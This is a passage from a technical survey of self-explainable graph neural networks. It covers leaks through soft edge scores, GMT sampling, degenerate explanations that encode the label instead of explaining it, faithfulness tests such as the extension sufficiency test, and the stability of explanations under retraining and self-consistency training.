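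This doesn't explain why RAGE trained well with the same technique. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that reliable hard scores will need more advanced methods.

### Soft scores and sampled subgraphs

Soft scores cause a further problem even if a user accepts that low-scored edges have some influence. A score of 0.6 is supposed to be the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, point out that the matching prediction is an average over all possible subgraphs:

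$$\mathbb{E}[g(R)] = \sum_{R \subseteq G} g(R) \prod_{e \in R} p_e \prod_{e \notin R} (1 - p_e)$$

Here $g$ is the classifier, and $p_e$ is the score of edge $e$. The products give the probability of drawing exactly the subgraph $R$ when each edge is kept or dropped independently. There are usually far too many subgraphs to run the classifier on each one, so networks such as GSAT run it once, on a graph whose edges carry the scores as weights. This computes $g(\mathbb{E}[R])$, the prediction for the average subgraph, rather than the average of the predictions.

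Averaging predictions over sampled subgraphs and using the shortcut of running the classifier once on the weighted graph can give opposite labels. Suppose two edges each have a score of 0.6 and the classifier predicts "toxic" if their total weight is above 1.1. In a sampled subgraph, each edge has weight 0 or 1, so the classifier predicts "toxic" only if both are present. This happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of draws, so the averaged prediction is "not toxic". The weighted graph has a total weight of 1.2, so the shortcut predicts "toxic".

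Chen and colleagues prove that the mismatch occurs even without a cut-off like this one, in a linear GNN with more than one round. Suppose a message crosses an edge with a score of 0.6 and returns across it in the next round. A sampled subgraph contains the edge for both steps or for neither, so the message returns with an average weight of 0.6. In the weighted graph, the message is multiplied by 0.6 at each step and returns with a weight of 0.36.

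Their remedy is GMT, which has two versions. GMT-sam samples several subgraphs, runs the classifier on each and averages the predictions. More samples provably give a closer approximation, although in the experiments performance levelled off after a moderate number. Training then freezes the extractor and fits a new classifier that does not need repeated sampling. GMT-lin does not sample, and applies the scores in only one round of message passing.

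Chen and colleagues also propose a score called counterfactual fidelity. In theory, it requires predictions to differ noticeably whenever two graphs have clearly different true label probabilities. In practice, they replace the extractor's scores with random ones that have a similar mean and spread before the final conversion to the 0–1 scale, and measure how much the prediction moves:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\left(g(\tilde{R}_i),\, g(R)\right)$$

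$R$ is the graph weighted by the extractor's scores, and each $\tilde{R}_i$ is the same graph with random scores. The distance $d$ is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. A low value means the prediction hardly depends on which edges the extractor marked as relevant. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's value was a third to a half of that for simulated sampling with 10 or 100 draws.

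The table shows accuracy and motif recovery on Spurious-Motif, with a GIN as the underlying network. Recovery is again the AUC-ROC for the motif's edges.

| Strength of the bias | Accuracy: GSAT / GMT-lin / GMT-sam | Recovery: GSAT / GMT-lin / GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5 / 47.7 / 60.1 | 74.5 / 76.1 / 85.5 |
| 0.7 | 43.6 / 53.1 / 54.3 | 73.0 / 76.5 / 84.7 |
| 0.9 | 45.4 / 46.2 / 55.8 | 65.3 / 80.6 / 73.5 |

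GMT-sam's lead in accuracy depends on the retrained classifier. With the classifier from the sampling stage, its accuracy was 46.9%, 48.8% and 46.8%, much closer to GSAT's. Retraining GSAT's classifier in the same way barely helped, so the sampling seems to have produced a better extractor. The lead is also smaller when compared with the 52.7% that Miao and colleagues reported for GSAT at a strength of 0.5.

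None of this shows that the prediction depends only on the displayed edges. Recovery measures plausibility. Counterfactual fidelity changes the scores of all the edges, so a network could do well on it by being sensitive to edges outside the explanation. Sampling still lets low-scoring edges influence the prediction, because an edge with a score of 0.2 enters a fifth of the draws. On the line graph, b's average value after one round would be 3.7 with c at 4 and 4.9 with c at 10, the same as in the weighted graph. GMT-lin also runs its other rounds on the full, unweighted graph, so edges outside the explanation can affect the node vectors before the scores take effect. GMT makes the scores a better description of how much each edge counts, but a user who sees only the top edges still misses what the others contribute.

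### When the extractor selects something else

Even if a network has hard scores and the other three remedies, so that its classifier receives only the explanation, the complement can still change the prediction. The extractor processes the whole graph before selecting a subgraph, and the remedies don't ensure that it selects the same one after the complement changes.

In Motif2, for example, the extractor might select exactly the house when the base is a ladder. If a test replaces the ladder with a wheel, the extractor might select half of the house and some of the wheel's spokes, and the classifier could then predict "crane" from these edges. The original explanation would not be sufficient, even though the classifier used only the selected edges both times.

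The same thing can happen in a lender's network. Suppose an applicant has a good salary and one missed payment, and the extractor displays the salary for men and the missed payment for women. The classifier never receives the applicant's gender and bases each decision only on the displayed fact. Changing the applicant's gender would still reverse the decision, but gender would appear in neither explanation.

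A stable extractor with an injective, leak-free classifier would give strictly faithful explanations. But Azzolin and colleagues call this a conceptual blueprint rather than a design, partly because other researchers have questioned whether GNNs can learn to be truly injective. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training, contrastive learning or data augmentation could improve sufficiency, but they leave testing these to future work.

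A sufficiency score can't distinguish a leak from an unstable extractor, because computing it means running the whole network on every altered graph. An auditor with access to both the extractor and the classifier could distinguish them by changing the node features outside the explanation while holding the relevance scores fixed. If the output changes, the classifier is using information from outside the explanation. If the output changes only when the extractor runs again, the change comes from the extractor's new relevance scores.

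Either kind of failure is easier to prove than to rule out. Azzolin and colleagues describe a simple search that repeatedly samples an altered version of the graph outside the displayed subgraph, stopping when the model's output changes by more than a set threshold. If the search finds no such change, a failure is still possible unless it has tried every permitted version.

No useful extractor can be stable under every change. If the new complement contains a crane motif, an extractor that detects motifs should select it. It is reasonable to require stability only under changes that are irrelevant to the label, and researchers often don't know which changes those are in real molecules.

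## Can the displayed subgraph encode the answer instead of explaining it?

A classifier that receives only the displayed subgraph can still predict the right label when that subgraph is irrelevant to the label. The extractor processes the whole graph before selecting a subgraph, so it can infer the label and encode it in its selection. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation degenerate if it signals the predicted label to the classifier but is unrelated to how the network inferred that label.

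### Red, blue, green and violet nodes

Their example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each of its 5,000 graphs consists of red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. With $n_{\text{red}}$ and $n_{\text{blue}}$ for the two counts, the following extractor $e$ and classifier $g$ solve the task perfectly:

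$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if } n_{\text{red}} \geq n_{\text{blue}} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if } n_{\text{blue}} > n_{\text{red}} \end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R \text{ is the green node} \\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is the violet node} \\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, the extractor compares the counts and displays the violet node, which the classifier maps to the label "positive". Every graph contains both a violet node and a green node, so they carry no information about the label. The network's accuracy must come from the red and blue nodes, which never appear in an explanation. Yet a user who studied many such explanations would conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive and green ones make it negative.

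The remedies for leaks don't help here because nothing leaks. The relevance scores are exactly 0 or 1, and the classifier uses only the violet node. The explanation is therefore faithful to the classifier, which is all that the argument from design can guarantee. But the user wants to know why the network as a whole called the graph positive, and the reason is the blue majority.

The code is also arbitrary. Swapping the two colours in both the extractor and the classifier gives an equally accurate network in which green means positive. Two perfectly accurate networks can therefore display the same node for opposite classes.

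A green node might make a user suspicious. The lender's network encoded its answers in the same way, by displaying a salary for men and a missed payment for women, but an auditor would see a sensible reason every time.

### Why the training objectives allow it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that five self-explainable GNNs can reach the lowest possible risk with explanations of this kind. Risk is the expected loss over all the graphs that the data source could produce, not just those in the training set. The five are GSAT, LRI (which has the same objective as GSAT), GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL. The theorem assumes that:

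- a fixed rule $\phi$ determines each graph's label;
- there is an anchor set, meaning one node $z_y$ for each class $y$, and every graph contains all of these nodes;
- the extractor produces hard scores, which are 0 and 1 for SMGNN and CAL, and the prior $r$ and 1 for the other three;
- the explanation contains at least one node.

Under these assumptions, the extractor $e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}$ and the classifier $g(z_y) = y$ together achieve optimal risk.

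For SMGNN and the three designs with GSAT's objective, the argument is similar to the one for minimal explanations. When predictions are perfect, the only term left in the objective is a penalty that grows with the number of displayed nodes, and every permitted explanation has at least one node. The table shows the penalties for the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes, before they are multiplied by their strength, assuming the classifier gets the label right in every case.

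| Explanation | Nodes | SMGNN size penalty | GSAT penalty, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violet node | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| One blue node | 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 41 blue nodes | 41 | 0.40 | 14.6 |
| All red and blue nodes | 100 | 0.98 | 35.7 |

The 41 blue nodes would determine the label regardless of which other nodes were kept, but their size penalty is about 40 times that of the violet node. The loss is lower when the subgraph is small and the classifier can recover the label from it. No term depends on how the extractor found the label, so the loss is also the same whether the subgraph contains the violet node or a single blue one.

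CAL needs a different argument because it has no size penalty. It requires the prediction from the complement to be uninformative, but the complement's classifier can satisfy this by ignoring its input and giving every class the same probability. The red and blue nodes, which decide the label, can therefore stay in the complement without penalty.

Few real datasets have an exact anchor set, so Azzolin and colleagues prove a second version for subgraphs that needn't occur in every graph. The extractor sorts a collection of subgraphs into one group per class, and each graph must contain at least one subgraph from the group for its own label. If none of these subgraphs is larger than the true explanation, displaying them gives a risk at least as low as displaying the true explanation.

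Both theorems show only that such solutions exist and that the loss doesn't penalise them, so gradient descent may find a different solution. The extractor must also be able to compute the label before it selects anything. GISST's extractor, which scores an edge from the features of its two nodes, couldn't use the colour code because it can't count the other nodes. In GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin, the lower score is $r$ rather than 0, so the classifier still receives the rest of the graph at reduced weight, and a trained classifier may use it even though the one in the proof doesn't.

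### The same failure in text

Researchers working on text had already met this problem. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) studies models in which one part selects a few words and another predicts the label from them. In its toy example, the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The selection is as short as possible and predicts the label perfectly, but the words are irrelevant. A selector could also highlight a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones.

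*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) gives a more general proof. If the input determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, selecting at most one feature is enough to encode the label. If the loss also penalizes each additional selected feature, it favors a one-feature code. Azzolin and colleagues add a check of the actual losses of popular GNNs, including CAL's loss, which doesn't reward small explanations.

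Yu and colleagues noticed that a degenerate selection leaves the useful words behind. They added a third model that predicts the label from the unselected words, and trained the selector to make its predictions fail. They tested this on beer reviews with a selector that receives a predicted label as an extra input, which makes signalling easier. Without the third model, a separate predictor got 85.8% of the labels right from the unselected words alone, close to the main predictor's 87.0% from the selected ones. With the third model, accuracy was 73.6% from the unselected words and 85.3% from the selected ones. The third model helped, but the unselected words still contained a good deal of information about the label.

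Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for graphs. They point to DIR, which they say has a similar safeguard and still produced degenerate explanations. This is weak evidence, because DIR's complement classifier has no influence on the extractor. LECI's label discriminator is a much closer match, but their experiments don't include it. They also object, more convincingly, that an extractor under this pressure will move redundant and spuriously correlated parts into the explanation as well.

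Later work on images and tabular data tries to prevent a private code by training the classifier on random selections of the input. Azzolin and colleagues object that this is poorly suited to a counting task, because randomly deleting nodes from an RBGV graph can reverse the majority while the training label stays the same. The classifier would then learn from contradictory examples.

### Explanations known to be false

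A provider that controls a network's training can also deliberately train it to produce degenerate explanations, for example to hide its use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks to test the existing faithfulness scores. Earlier tests had compared scores with ground-truth explanations or with rankings of increasingly noisy ones, so nobody had checked whether the scores would reject explanations known to be false.

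The false explanations displayed a green or violet node in RBGV, background pixels in MNIST superpixels, and carbon or hydrogen atoms in Mutagenicity. SST2P is a version of SST2 in which every sentence has exactly one comma and one full stop, each an isolated node. Its false explanations displayed one or the other. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones or more accurate, so the problem could not be detected from their accuracy.

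For a score that measures sufficiency, the share of rejected explanations is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{G'}\ \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(G') \neq \hat{y}(G_i)\right]$$

where $G'$ runs over up to 50 altered graphs of the kind that the score uses. The team also counted an output close to even odds as a changed prediction. A necessity score rejects an explanation if some alteration leaves the label the same. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over SMGNN, GSAT and DIR. Ideally, every entry would be 100. A dash means that the explanation had no edges to delete.

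| Score | RBGV | MNIST superpixels | Mutagenicity | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Robust fidelity minus | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Complement swaps | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Fidelity plus | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust fidelity plus | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Fixed-budget necessity | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
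| Extension sufficiency test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The colour example explains most of the low figures on RBGV. Robust fidelity minus deletes only edges, which doesn't change the number of nodes of each colour. The swaps replace the complement with that of another graph with the same label, so one blue majority replaces another. Fidelity minus feeds the network only the displayed node. If that node is green, the input has no red or blue nodes, which counts as negative, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation passes.

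Necessity scores fail for a more basic reason. The classifier relies on the displayed node as a code for the answer, so removing it changes the prediction even if the node is irrelevant to the task. Combining sufficiency and necessity scores doesn't help either, because a green node in a negative graph passes both fidelity minus and fidelity plus.

### The extension sufficiency test

Each of the older scores tries one kind of change, and a false explanation can pass if the network doesn't react to that kind. The extension sufficiency test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues propose instead, allows any deletion outside the explanation and reports the worst result:

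$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R\, \subseteq\, G'\, \subseteq\, G} d\left(f(G),\, f(G')\right)$$

Here $f$ is the whole network, including the extractor, and $d$ measures how much its output changes. The test graphs $G'$ are all subgraphs of the input that contain the explanation. In the example, one of them keeps the violet node and all 40 red nodes but only 30 of the blue ones. Red is now the majority, so the extractor displays green. This flips the prediction, so the violet node fails the test.

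Trying every such graph is impossible for all but the smallest inputs, so the software samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same with the remaining edges. If the network counts exactly, only 2.8% of the samples from the graph with 60 blue and 40 red nodes lose the blue majority, so averaging over the samples would hide the failure.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) also draws its sufficiency samples from the graphs between the explanation and the input, and checks whether each one keeps the predicted class. Its robustness score would not detect a colour code, because it measures whether the explanation stays the same when edges change and the prediction doesn't. The explanation would keep showing the violet node as long as there was a blue majority.

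The number of samples, or budget, largely determines what EST can find. Fifty samples have a 76% chance of including one that reverses the 60–40 majority. For a graph with 70 blue and 30 red nodes, the chance is 0.2%. This is probably why EST missed about half of the false explanations on RBGV. For GSAT, larger budgets raised EST's rejection rate on RBGV to about 65%, while the rates for the other scores levelled off at around 17% or didn't improve.

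Random sampling is also inefficient. Deleting every blue node would reverse any blue majority in a single run, but an auditor would first have to suspect that colour matters. The software will also never happen to test the violet node alone, because all 101 other nodes would have to drop out of the same sample. Adding that case by hand would take almost no work, and fidelity minus already covers it.

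With an unlimited budget and a change of label as the criterion, EST accepts every prime implicant explanation and rejects any explanation that doesn't get the right label by itself. It also rejects minimal explanations that aren't prime implicants. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a prime implicant explanation can be degenerate. The colour code suggests it can. If a graph has 60 red nodes and no blue ones, no deletion can produce a blue majority, so the green node passes EST however many samples the auditor draws.

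A rejection doesn't prove that an explanation is false either. Graphs with half their nodes missing may be out of distribution, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceived user. They measured the false alarms on networks whose explanations contained everything relevant to the task, such as all the blue nodes of a positive graph, or the whole digit and its surroundings. EST rejected 1% to 7% of these explanations, while the swaps rejected 35% to 93%, which casts doubt on the swaps' high scores in the benchmark.

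That check covers only RBGV and the digits, where the team knew the rule. No comparable check exists for molecules, so some rejections on Mutagenicity may be false alarms caused by broken structures.

EST also can't detect surplus nodes or edges, because it never removes any part of the explanation. The whole graph always passes.

In a final experiment, the networks displayed explanations that would convince a reader, showing the digit and its immediate surroundings, but they also relied on two coloured patches in the corners of the image. Giving the patches the colours of other digits cut accuracy from almost 100% to below 4%. Fidelity minus rejected about half of the explanations and EST slightly more, while robust fidelity minus rejected none of SMGNN's explanations and 16% of GSAT's.

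### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same designs with their normal losses to see whether degenerate explanations arise by accident. They tuned the settings towards small explanations while keeping accuracy close to its usual level. DIR, which the theorem does not cover, keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and the team reduced this share to 1% on RBGV and 10% on SST2P. DIR failed to learn the other two datasets. The first figure in the table is accuracy, and the next three are the percentages of explanations that each test rejected. The last column describes typical explanations from the runs the team illustrated.

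| Dataset and network | Accuracy | EST | Fidelity minus | Robust fidelity minus | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 | one red or one blue node |
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 | the violet node or one blue node |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 | green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| MNIST superpixels, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | the digit and some background |
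| MNIST superpixels, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | background |
| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | scattered carbon and nitrogen atoms |
| Mutagenicity, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 | scattered carbon and hydrogen atoms |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |
| SST2P, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | punctuation or stop words |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | emotional words |

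The clearest case of an accidental code is an SMGNN run on RBGV. The network displayed the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and gave every node in a positive graph a score of zero. The theorem excludes empty explanations, but here an empty explanation evidently signaled the positive class. EST rejected 99% of the explanations for negative graphs in this run, and fidelity minus rejected none. Fidelity minus did much better in other runs, but its results had a standard deviation of 45 points across runs, so an auditor couldn't depend on it.

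GSAT's explanations on RBGV are harder to classify. It shows a red node for a negative graph and a blue node for a positive one. These nodes match the majority, and each is a minimal explanation, but they don't show that the network compared two counts. Almost every graph contains both colours, so the nodes could also simply encode the answer, and readers can't tell from the display whether they do.

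On the digits, 2.4% of GSAT's explanations were rejected, compared with 99.5% of SMGNN's. GSAT's explanations also matched the true digit better, with an AUC-ROC of 82.5. SMGNN's was 43.2, which means that SMGNN tended to rank the background above the digit. But the team raised SMGNN's size penalty from 0.01 to 1 for this experiment and didn't change GSAT's settings, so the comparison reflects more than the difference between the two designs.

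It is also unclear whether SMGNN used the background as a code. Some runs on the digits and the molecules scored every node below the threshold, so the team rescaled each graph's scores to run from 0 to 1 before choosing which nodes to display. The classifier may have received the digit at nearly the same weight as the background. The rejections are good evidence that the explanations leave out something the network used, but the cause could be a leak through soft scores rather than a signal from the extractor.

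The results on SST2P show that a low rejection rate can be misleading. GSAT passed every test because its scores were all close to 1, so its explanation was the entire sentence. SMGNN's low rate is a real success, since it picked out words such as those that express praise or dislike. On Mutagenicity, all three tests rejected a large share of the explanations, but nobody knows the full rule for these molecules, and Azzolin and colleagues admit that they can't tell from the pictures alone whether the explanations are faithful.

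Tai and colleagues attribute the degenerate explanations to overly strong size penalties. The experiments are consistent with this, because their settings favoured small explanations, but they didn't vary the penalty alone. The theorem also holds for a penalty of any strength, and for CAL, which has none. Weakening the penalty would therefore make the explanation less likely to encode the answer, but wouldn't rule it out. Tai and colleagues also found in earlier work that too weak a penalty fills the explanation with irrelevant edges.

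## Do built-in explanations repeat themselves?

An auditor can check whether a built-in explanation is stable without knowing which subgraph is correct. They can retrain the network with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, and compare the explanations of the same graph. They can also feed the explanation subgraph back into the same network and check whether the extractor selects it again.

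Tai, Zhong and colleagues applied the first test in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) and the second in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2026).

### Retraining with another seed

Explanations varied considerably between random seeds, even when the data and model design were the same. An online summary of *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports this variation as structural Hamming distance, the number of edges on which two explanations disagree. SMGNN's average distance was 10.4 on BA-2Motifs, 16.1 on Benzene and 12.7 on Mutagenicity. GSAT's averages were lower, at 4.6, 6.9 and 10.1. Mutagenicity molecules have only about 30 atoms, so an average disagreement of 10 or more edges is large.

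They don't prove that any single explanation is unfaithful, since networks trained from different seeds may rely on different edges. Post-hoc explainers avoid this ambiguity because the network stays fixed and only the explainer's starting point is random. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), repeated runs of GNNExplainer on Tree-Grid had an average distance of 4.39 between their six top-ranked edges, compared with 1.38 for PGExplainer. Adding a training term that aligns internal vectors cut these distances to 2.13 and 0.13.

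Tai and colleagues trace the variation in self-explainable GNNs to redundancy, meaning edges that get high scores without helping the prediction. They attribute this redundancy to weak limits on the explanation's size. In SMGNN, for example, the penalty for raising one edge's score from 0 to 1 adds $\beta/|E|$ to the loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is 0.017 in a graph of 30 edges and only 0.005 in a graph of 100. When an edge barely affects the loss, its final score can depend on where training started, so different seeds produce the same motif with different surplus edges.

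Developers can't easily fix this with a stronger penalty. The relevant part is large in some graphs and small in others, so a penalty weak enough to keep all of a large part also allows surplus edges in graphs where the part is small. Developers also tend to choose the penalty strength with the best validation accuracy. This favours weak penalties, because losing part of a motif lowers accuracy, while including a few surplus edges usually doesn't.

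### Averaging over several models

The team's remedy, Explanation Ensemble, combines the scores of several independently trained models. For example, if a motif edge scores 0.95 in each of five models, its average is 0.95. A surplus edge that scores 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other four averages 0.26.

According to the summary, the ensemble reduced SMGNN's distances to 5.0 on BA-2Motifs, 8.6 on Benzene and 6.2 on Mutagenicity, about half the original values. Averaging five independent sources of noise would reduce the spread to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 45%, of its original value, so much of the variation seems to behave like random noise. Recovery of the known explanation (AUC-ROC) rose from 84.4 to 91.4 on Benzene and from an already high 99.3 to 99.6 on BA-2Motifs.

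An explanation averaged over an ensemble describes the group of models, which is a problem for an auditor who has to judge one of them. Suppose a lender trains five networks and deploys the only one that relies on gender. If the relevant edge scores 0.9 in that network and 0.05 in the other four, the average is 0.22, and the displayed explanation omits gender. Averaging is safer when the lender decides with the whole ensemble.

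### Training for self-consistency

The second test needs only one model. An explanation is self-consistent if the extractor selects it again when it receives the explanation as its input. Tai and colleagues argue that this property is tied to faithfulness, which they define as getting the same prediction from the explanation alone. With $e$ for the extractor, $f$ for the whole network and $R = e(G)$, they write the link as

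$$f(R) = f(G) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad e(R) = e(G)$$

An extractor doesn't always return the same explanation when given its own explanation as input. For example, it might select a whole house from the full graph, but only four of the house's six edges when given the house alone. If the classifier predicts "house" from either subgraph, the prediction stays the same although the explanation changes.

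The reverse does hold when the classifier $g$ receives only the displayed subgraph. If $e(R) = R$, then

$$f(R) = g(e(R)) = g(R) = f(G)$$

Training needs this direction because it means a self-consistent explanation has perfect fidelity minus. But it guarantees sufficiency only when the entire complement is removed, and a self-consistent extractor could still be unstable under other changes.

To train for self-consistency, the team first trains a self-explainable GNN in the usual way. It then freezes the GNN that computes the node vectors and fine-tunes the rest of the extractor and the classifier with an added term:

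$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} + \lambda \sum_{(u,v)\in E}\left|p_{uv}^{(1)} - p_{uv}^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $p_{uv}^{(1)}$ is an edge's score in the first pass, $p_{uv}^{(2)}$ is its score when the model takes the explanation as input, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight. An edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.30 adds $0.50\lambda$ to the loss.

Tai and colleagues (May 2026) compare networks before and after this fine-tuning. GAT here is a self-explainable design trained only for classification, with no size penalty. Fidelity minus here is the percentage of graphs whose label changes, and the last column gives the average relevance score of all edges as a percentage.

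| Network | Recovery, Benzene | Recovery, Mutagenicity | Fidelity minus, Mutagenicity | Average score, Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 → 85.1 | 91.7 → 81.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 89 → 100 |
| CAL | 77.6 → 88.7 | 96.4 → 96.5 | 2.1 → 0.0 | 73 → 50 |
| CAL, size constraint added | 77.6 → 89.9 | 96.4 → 97.9 | 2.1 → 4.2 | 73 → 10 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 → 90.1 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 21 → 10 |
| GSAT | 90.7 → 92.8 | 99.0 → 99.4 | 1.1 → 0.2 | 44 → 47 |

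For SMGNN and GSAT, which already had a penalty, training for self-consistency improved other measures too. Recovery rose on both datasets, and accuracy on Mutagenicity rose from 89.5% to 91.2% for SMGNN and from 92.4% to 93.5% for GSAT. Explanations also varied less between seeds. In the summary, SMGNN's distance on Mutagenicity fell from 12.7 to 2.5 after fine-tuning, compared with 6.2 for the ensemble. Combining the two reduced it to 1.4.

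GAT shows that a perfectly repeatable explanation can be misleading. On Mutagenicity, its average score rose to almost exactly 100%, which means that the explanation became the whole molecule. The extractor can reproduce that explanation perfectly, and the prediction can't change because nothing has been removed. Fidelity minus therefore reached its ideal value, even though recovery fell by ten points. Adding a size constraint to GAT solved the problem and gave results identical to SMGNN's.

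The shape of the scoring function helps explain this collapse. Extractors usually turn a raw number into a score with the sigmoid function, which is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1. If the raw number falls from 4 to 3 between passes, the score falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, whereas a fall from 0 to −1 lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.27. Pushing scores towards 0 or 1 is therefore an easy way to make them consistent, and without a size penalty nothing determines which of the two the scores of unneeded edges approach.

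Some of the reported gains also depend on the baseline. The summary reports that GSAT's recovery on BA-2Motifs rose from 98.4 to 99.3 with self-consistency training. The May 2026 paper reports 99.3 without that training, after lowering the strength of GSAT's penalty from 1 to 0.05.

### Why scores change on the second pass

The same paper examines why the two passes disagree even though the network's weights stay the same. The extractor calculates an edge's score from the vectors of its two nodes, which contain messages from their neighbours. Feeding the explanation back in weakens some of those messages.

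On the line a–b–c from the earlier leak example, the extractor's value for b after one round is 7 in the first pass. With scores of 0.9 for ab and 0.2 for bc, that value falls to 3.7 in the second pass, so the extractor has to score both edges using a different value for b.

On datasets with known explanations, the edges that shift are mainly the unimportant ones, while the important ones stay fairly stable. Tai and colleagues propose that training sorts edges into three groups: those with a stable signal that makes their score high, those with a stable signal that makes it low, and "context-driven" edges, which have no signal of their own, so their scores depend on the surrounding messages.

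A size penalty affects this division by limiting the total score. Suppose a graph has six motif edges with scores of 0.95, fourteen edges with scores of 0.05 and ten context-driven edges that average 0.5. The total is 11.4. Lowering the context-driven average to 0.26 reduces the total to 9. Reducing it to 5 requires lowering the scores of the motif edges, which add up to 5.7 by themselves.

The paper's formal version gives a budget $K$ that is large enough with probability at least $q$:

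$$K \geq |E_p|\mu_p + |E_n|\mu_n + |E_c|\left(\mu_c + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}\right)$$

$E_p$, $E_n$ and $E_c$ are the edges with high signals, low signals and no signal, and each $\mu$ is the average score in its group. The bound is too loose to be of much use, because for $q = 0.8$ the last term adds 1 to the average score of every context-driven edge, although no score can exceed 1.

An experiment with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs measured how closely each edge's change in score correlated with the changes in neighbouring edges. Under weak penalties, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones. The correlation for important edges rose substantially at $\beta = 0.5$, and at $\beta = 1$ it could exceed that of the unimportant edges. Accuracy fell to about 93% and 81% at these two settings, respectively. Too strong a penalty evidently makes even the motif's scores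 unreliable.

These results fit the three groups but don't establish them. A motif edge may be stable because its neighbours are also motif edges with scores near 1, so the messages around it hardly change. That seems more likely on BA-2Motifs, where the nodes have identical features and the extractor can recognise a motif only by its surroundings. The paper acknowledges that it infers the groups from the edges' behaviour and offers no rigorous causal proof.

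### Self-denoising

Whatever the cause, an unstable score suggests that an edge is less important than it appears. Self-denoising lowers each edge's score in proportion to its instability:

$$\tilde{p}_{uv} = \max\left(0,\ \left(1 - \eta\left|p_{uv}^{(1)} - p_{uv}^{(2)}\right|\right)p_{uv}^{(1)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.80 in the first pass and 0.30 in the second gets (1 − 0.50) × 0.80 = 0.40. A motif edge with scores of 0.75 and 0.73 gets (1 − 0.02) × 0.75 = 0.735. The motif edge now ranks higher, although it ranked lower before. In this example, any $\eta$ above 0.13 is enough to reverse the order.

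The method does not require retraining the extractor and adds 4% to 6% to the computation, whereas an ensemble of five models adds about 400%. With GINs as the underlying networks, it improved recovery in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for GAT on Benzene, but many gains were only a few tenths of a point. With two other types of GNN, GSAT's recovery on BA-2Motifs fell very slightly.

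The corrected explanations were also more compact, but this was guaranteed because the formula can only lower scores. Fidelity minus gave mixed results. For GAT on Mutagenicity, it rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Tai and colleagues point out that the original explanation kept nearly the whole molecule, which makes a low value easy to get. They therefore rely mainly on agreement with known explanations, so their strongest evidence is about plausibility.

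Self-denoising can reduce faithfulness if a developer changes only the scores shown to the user. The classifier used the unstable edge at a weight of 0.80, so showing 0.40 would understate the edge's influence. The classifier has to predict again from the corrected scores, as it does in the paper's tests. Because the reweighted graphs may be unfamiliar to the classifier, the team also fine-tunes it for ten passes through the data. For CAL on BA-2Motifs, self-denoising alone raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.2%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 99.8%.

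A related method, presented in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), feeds GSAT's weighted graph back into its extractor several times and multiplies the scores from successive passes. An edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.30 ends with 0.24. An edge that scores 0.70 three times ends with 0.34, so even a perfectly stable edge loses weight.

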